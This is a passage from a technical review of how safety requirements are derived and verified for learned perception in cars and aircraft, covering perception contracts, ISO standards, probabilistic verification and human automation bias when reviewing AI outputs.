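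Pavlitska and colleagues applied both to a camera network with five weaknesses: poor generalisation to new situations, slow computation, lack of explainability, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Several weaknesses appear in both analyses because, for example, an unfamiliar object may be on the road by chance or because somebody put it there. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the threats from poor generalisation and from sensitivity to small changes as high. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, worry them more as an opportunity for attackers than as a source of accidents.

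One of their threats is a sticker that makes the network classify a road as empty when there is a vehicle on it. In the braking example, a sticker that works in one frame would probably work in all nine, so p⁹ would be a useless estimate.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and no experiment supports them. The safety goals are also too general to test. One requires reliable detection of objects "in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", but specifies no distance, time limit or miss rate. A designer would still need a calculation like the one for the braking car to find out whether a detector meets it.

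### Requirements that go out of date

Even a well-derived requirement is valid only for the car it was derived for. Suppose a software update increases the reaction time in the braking example from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. That leaves only six frames for detection, and the probability of a miss in every frame rises from 0.00002 to 0.0007, even if misses are independent. Neither the detector nor the 30 percent miss rate allowed in the requirements document has changed.

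In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use "requirements debt" to mean the build-up of outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, from companies including Volvo, Polestar, Zenseact and Aptiv, for about an hour each. They sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes.

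They describe several ways the debt grows. Developers retrain a model and it behaves differently, but nobody updates the description of what it should do. A new camera or lidar changes the resolution or range, but some of the documents and tests that depend on these aren't updated. Developers add a function such as predicting a pedestrian's path without stating how accurate the predictions must be. Rules also differ between markets. An engineering manager recalled that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, once set the only tests to satisfy, but individual countries now adjust the tests. Requirements for safety and security add to the debt when the evidence for them lags behind changes in the standards.

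These findings describe what people in the industry find difficult, but they don't measure how often an outdated requirement leads to a dangerous car. The sample centres on the Swedish car industry, and some of the links to debt are the researchers' interpretation. For example, they cite the remark that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software" as evidence of a testing backlog, although the speaker mentions no backlog. The mechanism is still plausible. Recording the assumptions next to each derived number would help, because an engineer who changes the reaction time could then see that the permitted miss rate depends on it.

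### What the standards ask for

The main standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either because the specification is insufficient or because a component performs insufficiently. Uber's design, which made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians, fits the first case. The standard also covers remote assistance that can create a hazard, such as the wrong answer Waymo's assistant gave about the school bus. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

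Its table of contents follows much the same order as the derivations above. Developers specify the function, identify hazards, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and look for "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness. They then verify sensing separately from planning and evaluate the risk from scenarios nobody has identified.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with learned components more directly. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by errors in an AI component's output, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that the risk is acceptable. According to its table of contents, one chapter covers deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, including defining the input space, restricting how often output errors occur, and designing metrics and thresholds. Another chapter discusses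 how numerical targets and qualitative arguments work together in a safety argument.

Neither document's published scope sets a detection distance or a miss rate. Both require a reasoned process, so a manufacturer has to derive and justify figures such as the 40 metres and nine frames for its own vehicle.

Both documents remain current in October 2026, but ISO is revising them. ISO began studying a working draft of the new ISO 21448 on 3 July. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February and registered the first parts of a new ISO 8800 series on 7 October. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover the details for methods such as machine learning. A separate report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases has been in preparation since June.

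Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods the agency expects to accept. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work together with one. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning at both levels.

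In June 2026, EASA's page still described these specifications as a proposal. They form a general framework. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

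## Perception errors that the controller can tolerate

In the braking example, the detector either found the pedestrian in a frame or missed her. Many perception outputs are instead measurements, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and these are nearly always slightly wrong. The designer has to work out how large the error can be before the car leaves its lane.

Suppose the controller repeatedly steers the car back by half the measured offset, and the car must stay within 0.4 metres of the centre. If x is the true offset and m the measured one, both positive to the left, the next offset is

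x′ = x − m/2

With a measurement error of e = m − x, this becomes x′ = (x − e)/2. If neither x nor e exceeds 0.4 metres in either direction, x′ is at most (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4 metres in either direction. A car that starts within the limit therefore stays within it for any number of steps. Unlike the calculation with missed frames, this one doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the car stays within the limit even with the worst allowed error at every step.

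In fog the error might reach 0.6 metres. If the car is 0.4 metres left of the centre and the module places it 0.2 metres right of the centre, the controller steers it another 0.1 metres to the left. The offset is now 0.5 metres, which breaks the limit.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract assigns a set M(x) of allowed outputs to each true state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

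- Conformance: h(x, w) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and all surroundings w, such as fog or darkness. The module's output always lies in the allowed set.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x). The controller keeps the system safe whichever allowed output it receives.

Here h stands for the sensor and perception module together, g for the controller, and f for the physics that turns the current state and the controller's command into the next state. R is the invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves when perception is perfect. In the lane example, R contains all offsets up to 0.4 metres, and M(x) contains all measurements within 0.4 metres of x.

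If M(x) contained every possible output, any module would conform, but no controller could tolerate all of them. Correctness would be easy to prove if M(x) contained only the exact truth, but no real module would conform.

The limit of 0.4 metres on the error is also stricter than the controller needs. It can tolerate any measurement for which x − m/2 stays between −0.4 and 0.4:

| True offset (m) | Tolerable measurements (m) |
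|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 1.6 |

When the car is in the centre, the controller can tolerate an error of 0.8 metres in either direction. At the limit, it can tolerate the module overestimating the offset by 1.2 metres but underestimating it by only 0.4 metres.

### Lane-keeping contracts built from data

Real vehicles have more complicated physics, so researchers build contracts with software. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a simulated electric car. Its perception module measures the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They divided the possible states into regions and did the following for each:

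1. Run the module on many simulated images and fit a linear formula that predicts its typical output from the true values. The formula captures any constant bias.
2. Search for the output closest to the typical one that would make the car break the invariant.
3. Allow every output that is closer than that to the typical one.

Hsieh and colleagues then replaced the perception module with an arbitrary choice from the allowed set, so that a program verifier could check the controller's code. The set is safe by design, but the module's outputs may fall outside it. In some conditions over 90 percent fell inside, and in others far fewer. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because they sampled the states uniformly and a real car doesn't visit them uniformly.

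Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, allowed sets with more complicated shapes. One program proposes a contract, written as a decision tree, that allows the harmless outputs in the data. A solver then looks for an output that the contract allows but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the first program proposes a new tree. In some cases the solver returned only false counterexamples, and the team accepted the contract without a full proof.

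The analysis used 24,144 pairs of true and measured values, divided into 40 regions. The original invariant required that the car's combined position and heading error never grow. This was too strict near the centre, where a tiny measurement error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side of the line, so that it steers away. Relaxing the invariant there raised the number of regions in which every training image was harmless from 22 to 30.

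For a car at constant speed, the program found contracts for all 30 of these regions and for eight of the other ten. The team tested the contracts on images from 800 new simulated drives. The contracts correctly classified 99.9 percent of outputs as harmless or harmful in the harmless regions, and 79.6 percent in the other regions, where a checker needs contracts more.

Checking a contract can reveal an error that the drive does not. In one image, the module detected two lanes on a three-lane road and misidentified the car's lane. The car still satisfied the invariant at low speed, but would have violated it at a higher speed. The output violates the contract at any speed, because the contract must hold for every speed in its range.

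Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts. Let a be the true offset minus the measured one, in metres, and b the true heading minus the measured one, in radians. For a car 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly towards it, part of one contract reads:

if a + b < 0.163, then b < 0.132

A person can read this rule, but would hardly think of adding metres to radians.

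### Automatic landing, and what the proof covers

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite order. They first chose an allowed set large enough to contain about nine in ten of the module's outputs, then searched for conditions in which that set was safe.

The simulated aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of successively smaller boxes as it descends. A program computes a region that contains every path the aircraft could take while the module's outputs satisfy a given contract. If this region extends outside the boxes, the program splits the starting positions into smaller groups, discards some lighting conditions in which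 the module performs badly, and builds a new contract.

After 12 rounds, the computed region stayed inside the boxes. The program had discarded much of the dimmest light and a range of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten in the discarded conditions broke it.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays inside the boxes if every output conforms to the contract. Nobody can prove that every output does, because nobody has a formal description of the images that a given position and light can produce. Li and colleagues therefore estimated conformance from about 40,000 samples, of which 92.4 percent conformed. If a share p̂ of n samples conforms, the true share p satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

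p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.001, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points. The formula covers only outputs drawn from the same mix of positions and lighting. It also assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

The proof applies only if every output conforms, so even an exact figure of 92.4 percent would not mean a 92.4 percent chance of a safe landing. In the 30 test landings, about 410 of 30,000 outputs did not conform, an average of 14 per landing. One aircraft left the computed region but still met the requirement. The controller can presumably recover from an isolated bad output in the next frame, but the proof doesn't cover that. The evidence that these landings are safe therefore comes largely from the simulations, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

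The conformance target is also a choice, and a lower target gives a smaller allowed set, which makes correctness easier to prove. For a racing drone with a very sensitive perception module, Li and colleagues lowered the target from 90 to 70 percent. The program then proved that the drone passes safely through its gates, but only for allowed sets that excluded over a quarter of the sampled outputs. All 20 simulated flights succeeded. A claim that a system is "proved safe" with a perception contract therefore means little without the conformance figure.

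### Inverting the contract while the car drives

Checking conformance requires the true state. Engineers have it in a simulator or on a test track with extra sensors, but a car on the road has only the module's output. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output y, its inverse gives all the states that could have produced y:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

Suppose the module reports that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and the contract allows this output for any true distance from 22 to 33 metres. The correction software picks the riskiest of these distances, 22 metres, and the controller brakes for that distance. If the module conforms to the contract, the true distance is at least 22 metres, so the braking is sufficient.

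The team trained a network to estimate the inverse instead of computing it from a proven contract. The training data were about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving. The network has random weights, so repeated queries return different states, and the software treats these as the set M⁻¹(y). On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

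The test of the correction used a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. Three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception modules, it collided or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so the correction did not make it safe by simply stopping it.

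Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to outputs whose learned set did not contain the true state. This is plausible, but 8.8 percent of the test data had the same fault, so it may have occurred in the successful runs too. Comparing how often it occurred in failed and successful runs would show how much it contributed.

The safety proof for the correction also assumes that a command which is safe for the riskiest state is safe for every less risky one. This suits following distance, because braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one 33 metres ahead, but it suits steering less well. In the lane example with errors of up to 0.6 metres, a measurement of zero could come from a car at either limit, 0.4 metres to the left or right of the centre. If the software assumes the car is at the left limit, the controller moves it 0.2 metres to the right. If the car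 was really at the right limit, it ends up 0.6 metres from the centre.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of safety

Contracts do not distinguish among allowed outputs, or between a system that is usually safe and one that rarely is. A designer can instead calculate the probability that the system meets its requirement from the rate of each kind of detector error.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn, Murray and others, does this for a car approaching a crosswalk. The car has to stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. In temporal logic, the main rule for pedestrians is

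□( (pedestrian present ∧ car in the last cell before the crosswalk) ⇒ speed = 0 )

The detector's error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gave each answer for each true class. The chapter has a separate matrix for each distance range, computed by running a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving data. Of the 2,907 labelled pedestrians within 10 metres, the detector correctly identified 1,849 (64 percent), classified 56 as other obstacles and missed 1,002.

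The controller's next move depends on the detector's answer. The probability that the car goes from state s to state s′, when the true class is c, is therefore

Pr(s → s′) = Σ P(y | c)

where the sum covers every answer y that makes the controller choose that move. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, and standard software can compute how likely the chain is to satisfy the rule. For example, if a car has to brake in at least two of its last three steps, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 64 percent of steps, it stops in time with probability 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³ ≈ 0.70.

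The model samples a new perception output at every step, so misses are independent of each other and the model may overstate the car's safety, as the braking calculation did. The chapter also leaves out tracking, which could make up for some of the misses.

According to the chapter, a detector with higher recall does not always make the system better at meeting its requirement. A detector tuned to find more pedestrians usually also reports more that don't exist, and the car then stops at an empty crosswalk, which the requirement forbids.

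The matrix can also leave out errors that don't change what the planner does. If three pedestrians stand together and the detector finds two, the planner still stops the car. The chapter therefore counts how often the detector is right or wrong about statements such as "there is a pedestrian". But if such a statement covers everything at a given distance from the car, it can be counted as correct when the detector finds a pedestrian behind the car and misses one in front. To avoid this, the chapter divides the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car.

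The calculation also works backwards, from a target for the whole system to a requirement for the detector. In one example, the car must handle a pedestrian correctly with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. The detector must then find at least a fraction 1.02 − 0.063d of pedestrians, or about 96 percent at one unit and 71 percent at five. The target is only an illustration, since it falls to zero at ten units. The chapter acknowledges that its computed probabilities are far below what is often expected of such systems, which is between one failure in a million and one in a billion.

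The probabilities may also differ where the system is deployed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a Markov model with a range for each probability instead of a single value. Engineers verify the system for all values in these ranges, then use data from the new environment to estimate whether the true probabilities lie within them.

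### Scoring the change in the plan

Average precision penalises a missed car equally whether it is far away or directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weight errors by their effect on the planned path instead. They trained a neural planner on nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and a list of objects. The planner runs once with the reference labels o* and once with the detector's output o. The score, called PKL, is the difference between the two predictions, added up over future moments t:

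PKL = Σₜ D( p(xₜ | o*) ‖ p(xₜ | o) ), with D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Suppose the planner assigns a 90 percent probability to driving on and 10 percent to stopping when it has the correct list. A perfect detector would leave these probabilities unchanged and score zero. A false car directly ahead might reverse them, giving D = 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. A false pedestrian on the pavement might change them only to 88 and 12 percent, giving D ≈ 0.002.

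To test the score, Philion and colleagues generated pairs of faulty detections that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked differently by danger. In 79 percent of 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people's rankings matched PKL's. Comments suggested that some participants had not understood the task. The study also included only pairs that the two scores ranked differently, so it compares the scores but doesn't show that PKL predicts accidents.

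PKL depends on what its planner has learned. If the planner ignores pedestrians at the roadside, failing to detect them does not worsen the detector's score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends verifying the planner first and comparing scores only when they come from the same planner.

### Wrong outputs that the specification accepts

All these methods evaluate an output by what one controller or planner does with it, so they can accept outputs that a person would call wrong. In the lane example, the controller can tolerate a measurement of 1.6 metres when the true offset is 0.4. The contract from Astorga and colleagues quoted above, as printed, sets no lower limit on a, so it accepts an output that places the car 10.9 metres left of the centre when it is 0.9 metres left, provided the heading is right. This may do no harm in one step, because the car has to steer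 right anyway and the controller limits the steering angle.

Such an output can become dangerous when the controller changes. Suppose an update makes the lane-keeping controller correct the whole measured offset instead of half. A measurement of 1.6 metres at a true offset of 0.4 metres would then send the car 1.2 metres to the other side of the centre. The contract would be out of date, as the permitted miss rate was in the braking example after the reaction time changed.

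Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the controller matters in practice too. All three steering controllers were safe with perfect perception and used the same perception modules and learned inverse. Yet the correction recovered 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios for one controller, 12 for another and all 15 for the third. The controllers may also have steered the car into different positions, where the perception errors differed.

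Astorga and colleagues present a contract's dependence on the rest of the system as its main feature, since it allows harmless errors that a fixed tolerance would forbid. Updating a contract for a new controller also takes less work than building one from nothing. The software has to prove correctness again, but engineers can reuse the recorded pairs of true and measured values to test conformance, as long as the new controller keeps the vehicle in similar states. A designer who expects updates could also allow only outputs that several controllers tolerate. For the two lane-keeping controllers and a true offset of 0.4 metres, those outputs range from 0 to 0.8 metres.

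An error that the controller can tolerate may still matter if something else uses the perception output. Philion and colleagues tested a detector that got its best PKL score in a scene where it reported several people who did not exist. These false detections didn't affect the car's plan because it was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues point out that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement accurately. Its designer would have to include finding passengers in the system's requirements or write a separate specification for it.

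## What human checkers catch and miss

A program can compare outputs with labels, evaluate formulas and test whether an output satisfies a contract. A person still has to look at the frames it flags and decide whether the module, the label or the specification is wrong. How many errors people find depends on which frames they see and what the screen shows them.

### What the checker sees

Checkers usually see the module's boxes, tracks or segmentation map as an overlay on the camera image. For driving data, they can replay a recording and step through it frame by frame, often beside an overhead view of the lidar points. A replay shows when an object's predicted class flickers between frames, which can't be seen in a still image. A side-by-side view puts the output next to something to compare it with, such as an earlier scan of the same patient.

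In an overlay, a misplaced box is easier to notice than a missed pedestrian. The misplaced box stands out because the real object is visible next to it, while the missed pedestrian has no box to draw attention to her.

Some projects split the review into small questions. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, several people look at one highlighted object and answer "Is it a human?" and then "What is the person doing?" This saves work because drawing a box took people about 44 seconds on average. But these questions can't reveal an object that nobody highlighted.

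If checkers disagree, a project can collect more votes or ask a panel of experts. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who check one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that person, and may then overlook mistakes or judge good work too harshly. Mixing outputs from several sources and hiding their origins should reduce this bias.

A reviewer's judgment of an output can also differ from its score. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software*, reviewers accepted some bladder and oesophagus outlines with low overlap scores and rejected a lung outline with a good score. They were partly judging how easily a clinician could correct each outline, which overlap does not measure.

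### Choosing frames from millions

A camera running at ten frames a second produces a million frames in 28 hours, so people can review only a small fraction of them. Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate how often the module is wrong. If checkers find errors in 5 of 1,000 random frames, the error rate is probably between 0.2 and 1.2 percent, provided the frames are far enough apart to count as independent. Penquitt and colleagues estimated how many objects were missing from three of their datasets this way, using 600 random images from each. But random sampling finds few errors for the work involved. In the example above, checkers review 1,000 frames to find five errors for engineers to study.

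To find more errors, testers can select frames on which the module seems uncertain. They can look for low confidence scores, or train several copies of the network and look for disagreement, as De Fauw and colleagues did with retinal scans. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, train a second model to predict the perception module's errors from the raw sensor data. Its training examples come from inconsistencies between sensors or over time, so nobody has to label them. However, an error consistent across all the sensors produces no training example, and copies of a network can all be wrong with high confidence.

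The share of errors among selected frames is not the module's error rate. Suppose a program flags 20,000 of a million frames. Checkers review 500 flagged frames and find 100 errors, then review 500 of the others and find two. Pooling the results gives 102 errors in 1,000 frames, or 10.2 percent. The correct estimate weights each error by the inverse of π, the probability that its frame was selected:

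error rate ≈ (1/N) Σ 1/πᵢ

where N is the total number of frames and the sum covers every error found. A flagged frame had a 1 in 40 chance of selection and an unflagged one a 1 in 1,960 chance, so the estimate is (100 × 40 + 2 × 1,960) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.8 percent.

Two errors account for nearly half of that estimate. The true error rate among the unflagged frames could be from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. If the checkers had looked only at flagged frames, π would be zero for all the others, and no weighting could recover the overall rate.

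A third approach is to search for groups of similar failures, for example by clustering frames with similar internal features and looking for clusters with many errors. This can uncover a specific weakness, such as children in fog, but it exaggerates the weakness. Suppose a module is wrong in 2 percent of frames of every kind, and testers divide 10,000 frames into 200 groups of 50. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 8 percent or more through luck alone. Testers therefore need to collect new frames of the same kind before they report an error rate for the group.

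### Following a wrong suggestion

Checkers usually see the module's answer before forming their own, and the tendency to accept it too readily is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

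| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is large, but the wrong suggestions may not explain all of it. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the results do not carry over directly to practice.

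Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* by showing the same physicians different outlines of the same target. In radiotherapy for bladder cancer, software transfers the outline of the treatment area from one scan to the next, and a physician corrects it. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines from three methods in separate sessions. They saw the earlier scan alongside each outline but didn't know which method had produced it. The team measured 13 segments where two of the methods differed by more than 5 millimetres and nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the true position.

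In 151 of 169 comparisons, the segment that started out worse was still worse after correction. On average, the remaining error was

error after correction ≈ 0.70 × error before

The physicians did notice the worse outlines, since they usually moved them further, but they didn't move them far enough. The best physician removed 57 percent of the error and the worst removed none. Physicians with more than two years' experience of outlining did somewhat better.

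The physicians' final outlines depended on which method's outline they started from. The landmarks alone don't explain this, because about 75 percent of the distance between the two methods' outlines also remained after correction on the rest of the outline, where the team used no landmarks.

Editing software output can give a worse result than starting from scratch. In Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, two oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and later edited outlines made by software. The study measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for identical outlines.

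| Comparison | Drawn by hand | Edited AI outline |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist with expert reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with expert reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The unedited AI outlines scored 0.74. Editing improved them but left them less accurate than the hand-drawn ones, even though the oncologists agreed with each other more on the edited outlines. Anyone who measured quality by agreement between checkers would have concluded that the edited outlines were better than the hand-drawn ones.

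Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough. Treatment plans made from either kind of outline met the hospital's criteria, which supports this. But when a checker's job is to measure the software's errors, leaving a small error uncorrected makes the software look better than it is, whatever the reason.

The effect seems weaker when the right answer is obvious. The bladder has a clearer boundary than the prostate, and edited outlines of it were at least as close to the reference as hand-drawn ones. Consistent with this, Penquitt and colleagues found a bias for kitchen items but hardly any in KITTI. Bad suggestions may therefore have little effect on someone checking clearly visible cars, but more on someone checking distant or half-hidden pedestrians.

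### Which errors people recognise

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on checking machine-made annotations, using tables instead of images. The researchers asked 2,784 people whether an AI had read the right greenhouse gas figure from a company report, but had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves. People caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that broke one of the definitions shown at the bottom of every screen.

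A similar difference is likely in perception. A checker can see that a box has slipped off a car by comparing the two, but has to remember that the annotation manual excludes side mirrors to notice that a box wrongly includes them.

### Errors with no mark on the screen

A missing mark can mislead a checker as much as a wrong one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study from July 2026 in which ten people read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The readers were experienced, with a median of 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

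On healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers unexpectedly did better with the AI, clearing 39 percent compared with 21 percent without it. They may have learned to dismiss the marks. Or they may have become more reluctant to report a cancer in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers as well as clear more healthy cases. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

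Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The rate at which readers fixed their gaze on the unmarked cancers fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, and each fixation became only slightly shorter. Sensitivity fell much more, so readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided against reporting it.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), AI support improved cancer detection. Radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but it leaves less time to find one the AI has missed.

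Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* that experienced radiologists were less likely to be misled by false AI marks. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI mark. The three least experienced were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked places in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI.

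With AI, the nine readers also found 97 percent of the real aneurysms, up from 88 percent without it. However, the team selected scans for the AI's correct or false marks, not for aneurysms it had missed. Many readers said they trusted that the software was tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. The mammography results suggest that even experienced readers should worry about this.

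All these experiments contain far more errors than a checker would normally meet. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 mammography cases. Beck and colleagues' participants spent 48 seconds on each of their later tables. At that pace, someone checking a perception module that is wrong in one frame in 1,000 would see an error about once every 13 hours. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Detection rates may therefore be lower in routine review than in these experiments.

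### Does a detailed display earn too much trust?

A display can also look more reliable than the data behind it. Suppose a car's screen draws every detected pedestrian as the same walking figure. A detection with a confidence of 0.62 then looks as certain as one with 0.97, and the tracker's smoothing hides the flicker that would have warned the checker.

People plausibly trust such a display more than plain boxes, but none of the experiments above tests this, because none changes the amount of detail while keeping the errors the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar concern about text, that fluent explanations may convey more confidence than the output deserves, and calls it plausible but not directly tested. An experiment could show the same faulty detections to two groups, to one as plain rectangles with confidence scores and to the other as realistic figures, and compare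 how many faults each group reports.

### Countermeasures

Asking people to judge before they see the machine's output gives the project an answer that the machine has not influenced, but it does not guarantee a better final answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some revised them because the AI's output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A project can keep both answers and use the first to measure the module's errors. Penquitt and colleagues similarly collected some labels without a suggested class to find out how much the suggestion mattered.

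In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than those who did not. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so accuracy changed little. If the aim is to find errors, it may be better to have one person flag them and another correct them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

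People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Hiring only sceptics would be premature, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting everything would have scored 57 percent, and accepting everything 43 percent. Where only one output in 100 is wrong, a habit of rejecting correct outputs would lose far more accuracy than it gained.

Planting errors helps measure how many errors checkers miss. If a checker catches a share r of the planted errors and reports n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is n / r. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones because catch rates differ by type of error. If a checker reports 62 real errors, the 82 percent catch rate for misspelled numbers gives an estimated total of 76. If the real errors were violations of a definition, which have a catch rate of 31 percent, the estimate would be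 200.

Beck and colleagues' results give little support for the idea that planted errors also keep people alert. Half of their participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half saw three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they did afterwards. Nobody told the participants that the suggestions were wrong, so feedback might still help.

Two independent reviews can provide an estimate of the total number of errors. If the first checker finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total is about n₁n₂ / m. If n₁ = 60, n₂ = 50 and m = 40, the estimate is 75 errors. The checkers have found 70 different errors, so about five remain. If both checkers overlook the same unmarked pedestrians because they rely on the same overlay, m is too large and the estimate is too low.

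Adding reviewers who all start from the machine's output does not solve this. When Guberina and colleagues combined the corrected outlines of all 13 physicians, 62 percent of the original error remained, which was not significantly better than the individual average.

Using the machine as the second reviewer, instead of showing its answer to the first reviewer, keeps their judgements separate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, where two people normally review each case. Replacing the second reviewer with Google's AI would have reduced reading time by 32 percent and increased cancer detection by 17.7 percent. A later trial at 12 sites showed that the AI's threshold needed recalibrating for current data.

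For routine monitoring, the European guidance *ESR Essentials* suggests tracking how closely final outlines match the AI's and how long people spend adjusting them. If the outlines match more closely and people spend less time adjusting them, but the AI has not changed, people may be accepting its output too readily. They may also have become quicker or received easier cases, so a project would need some outlines drawn without AI to distinguish between these explanations.

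### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can review far more frames than a person can. Its usefulness as a checker depends on how often it is right when the module is wrong, and its overall accuracy can be a poor measure of that.

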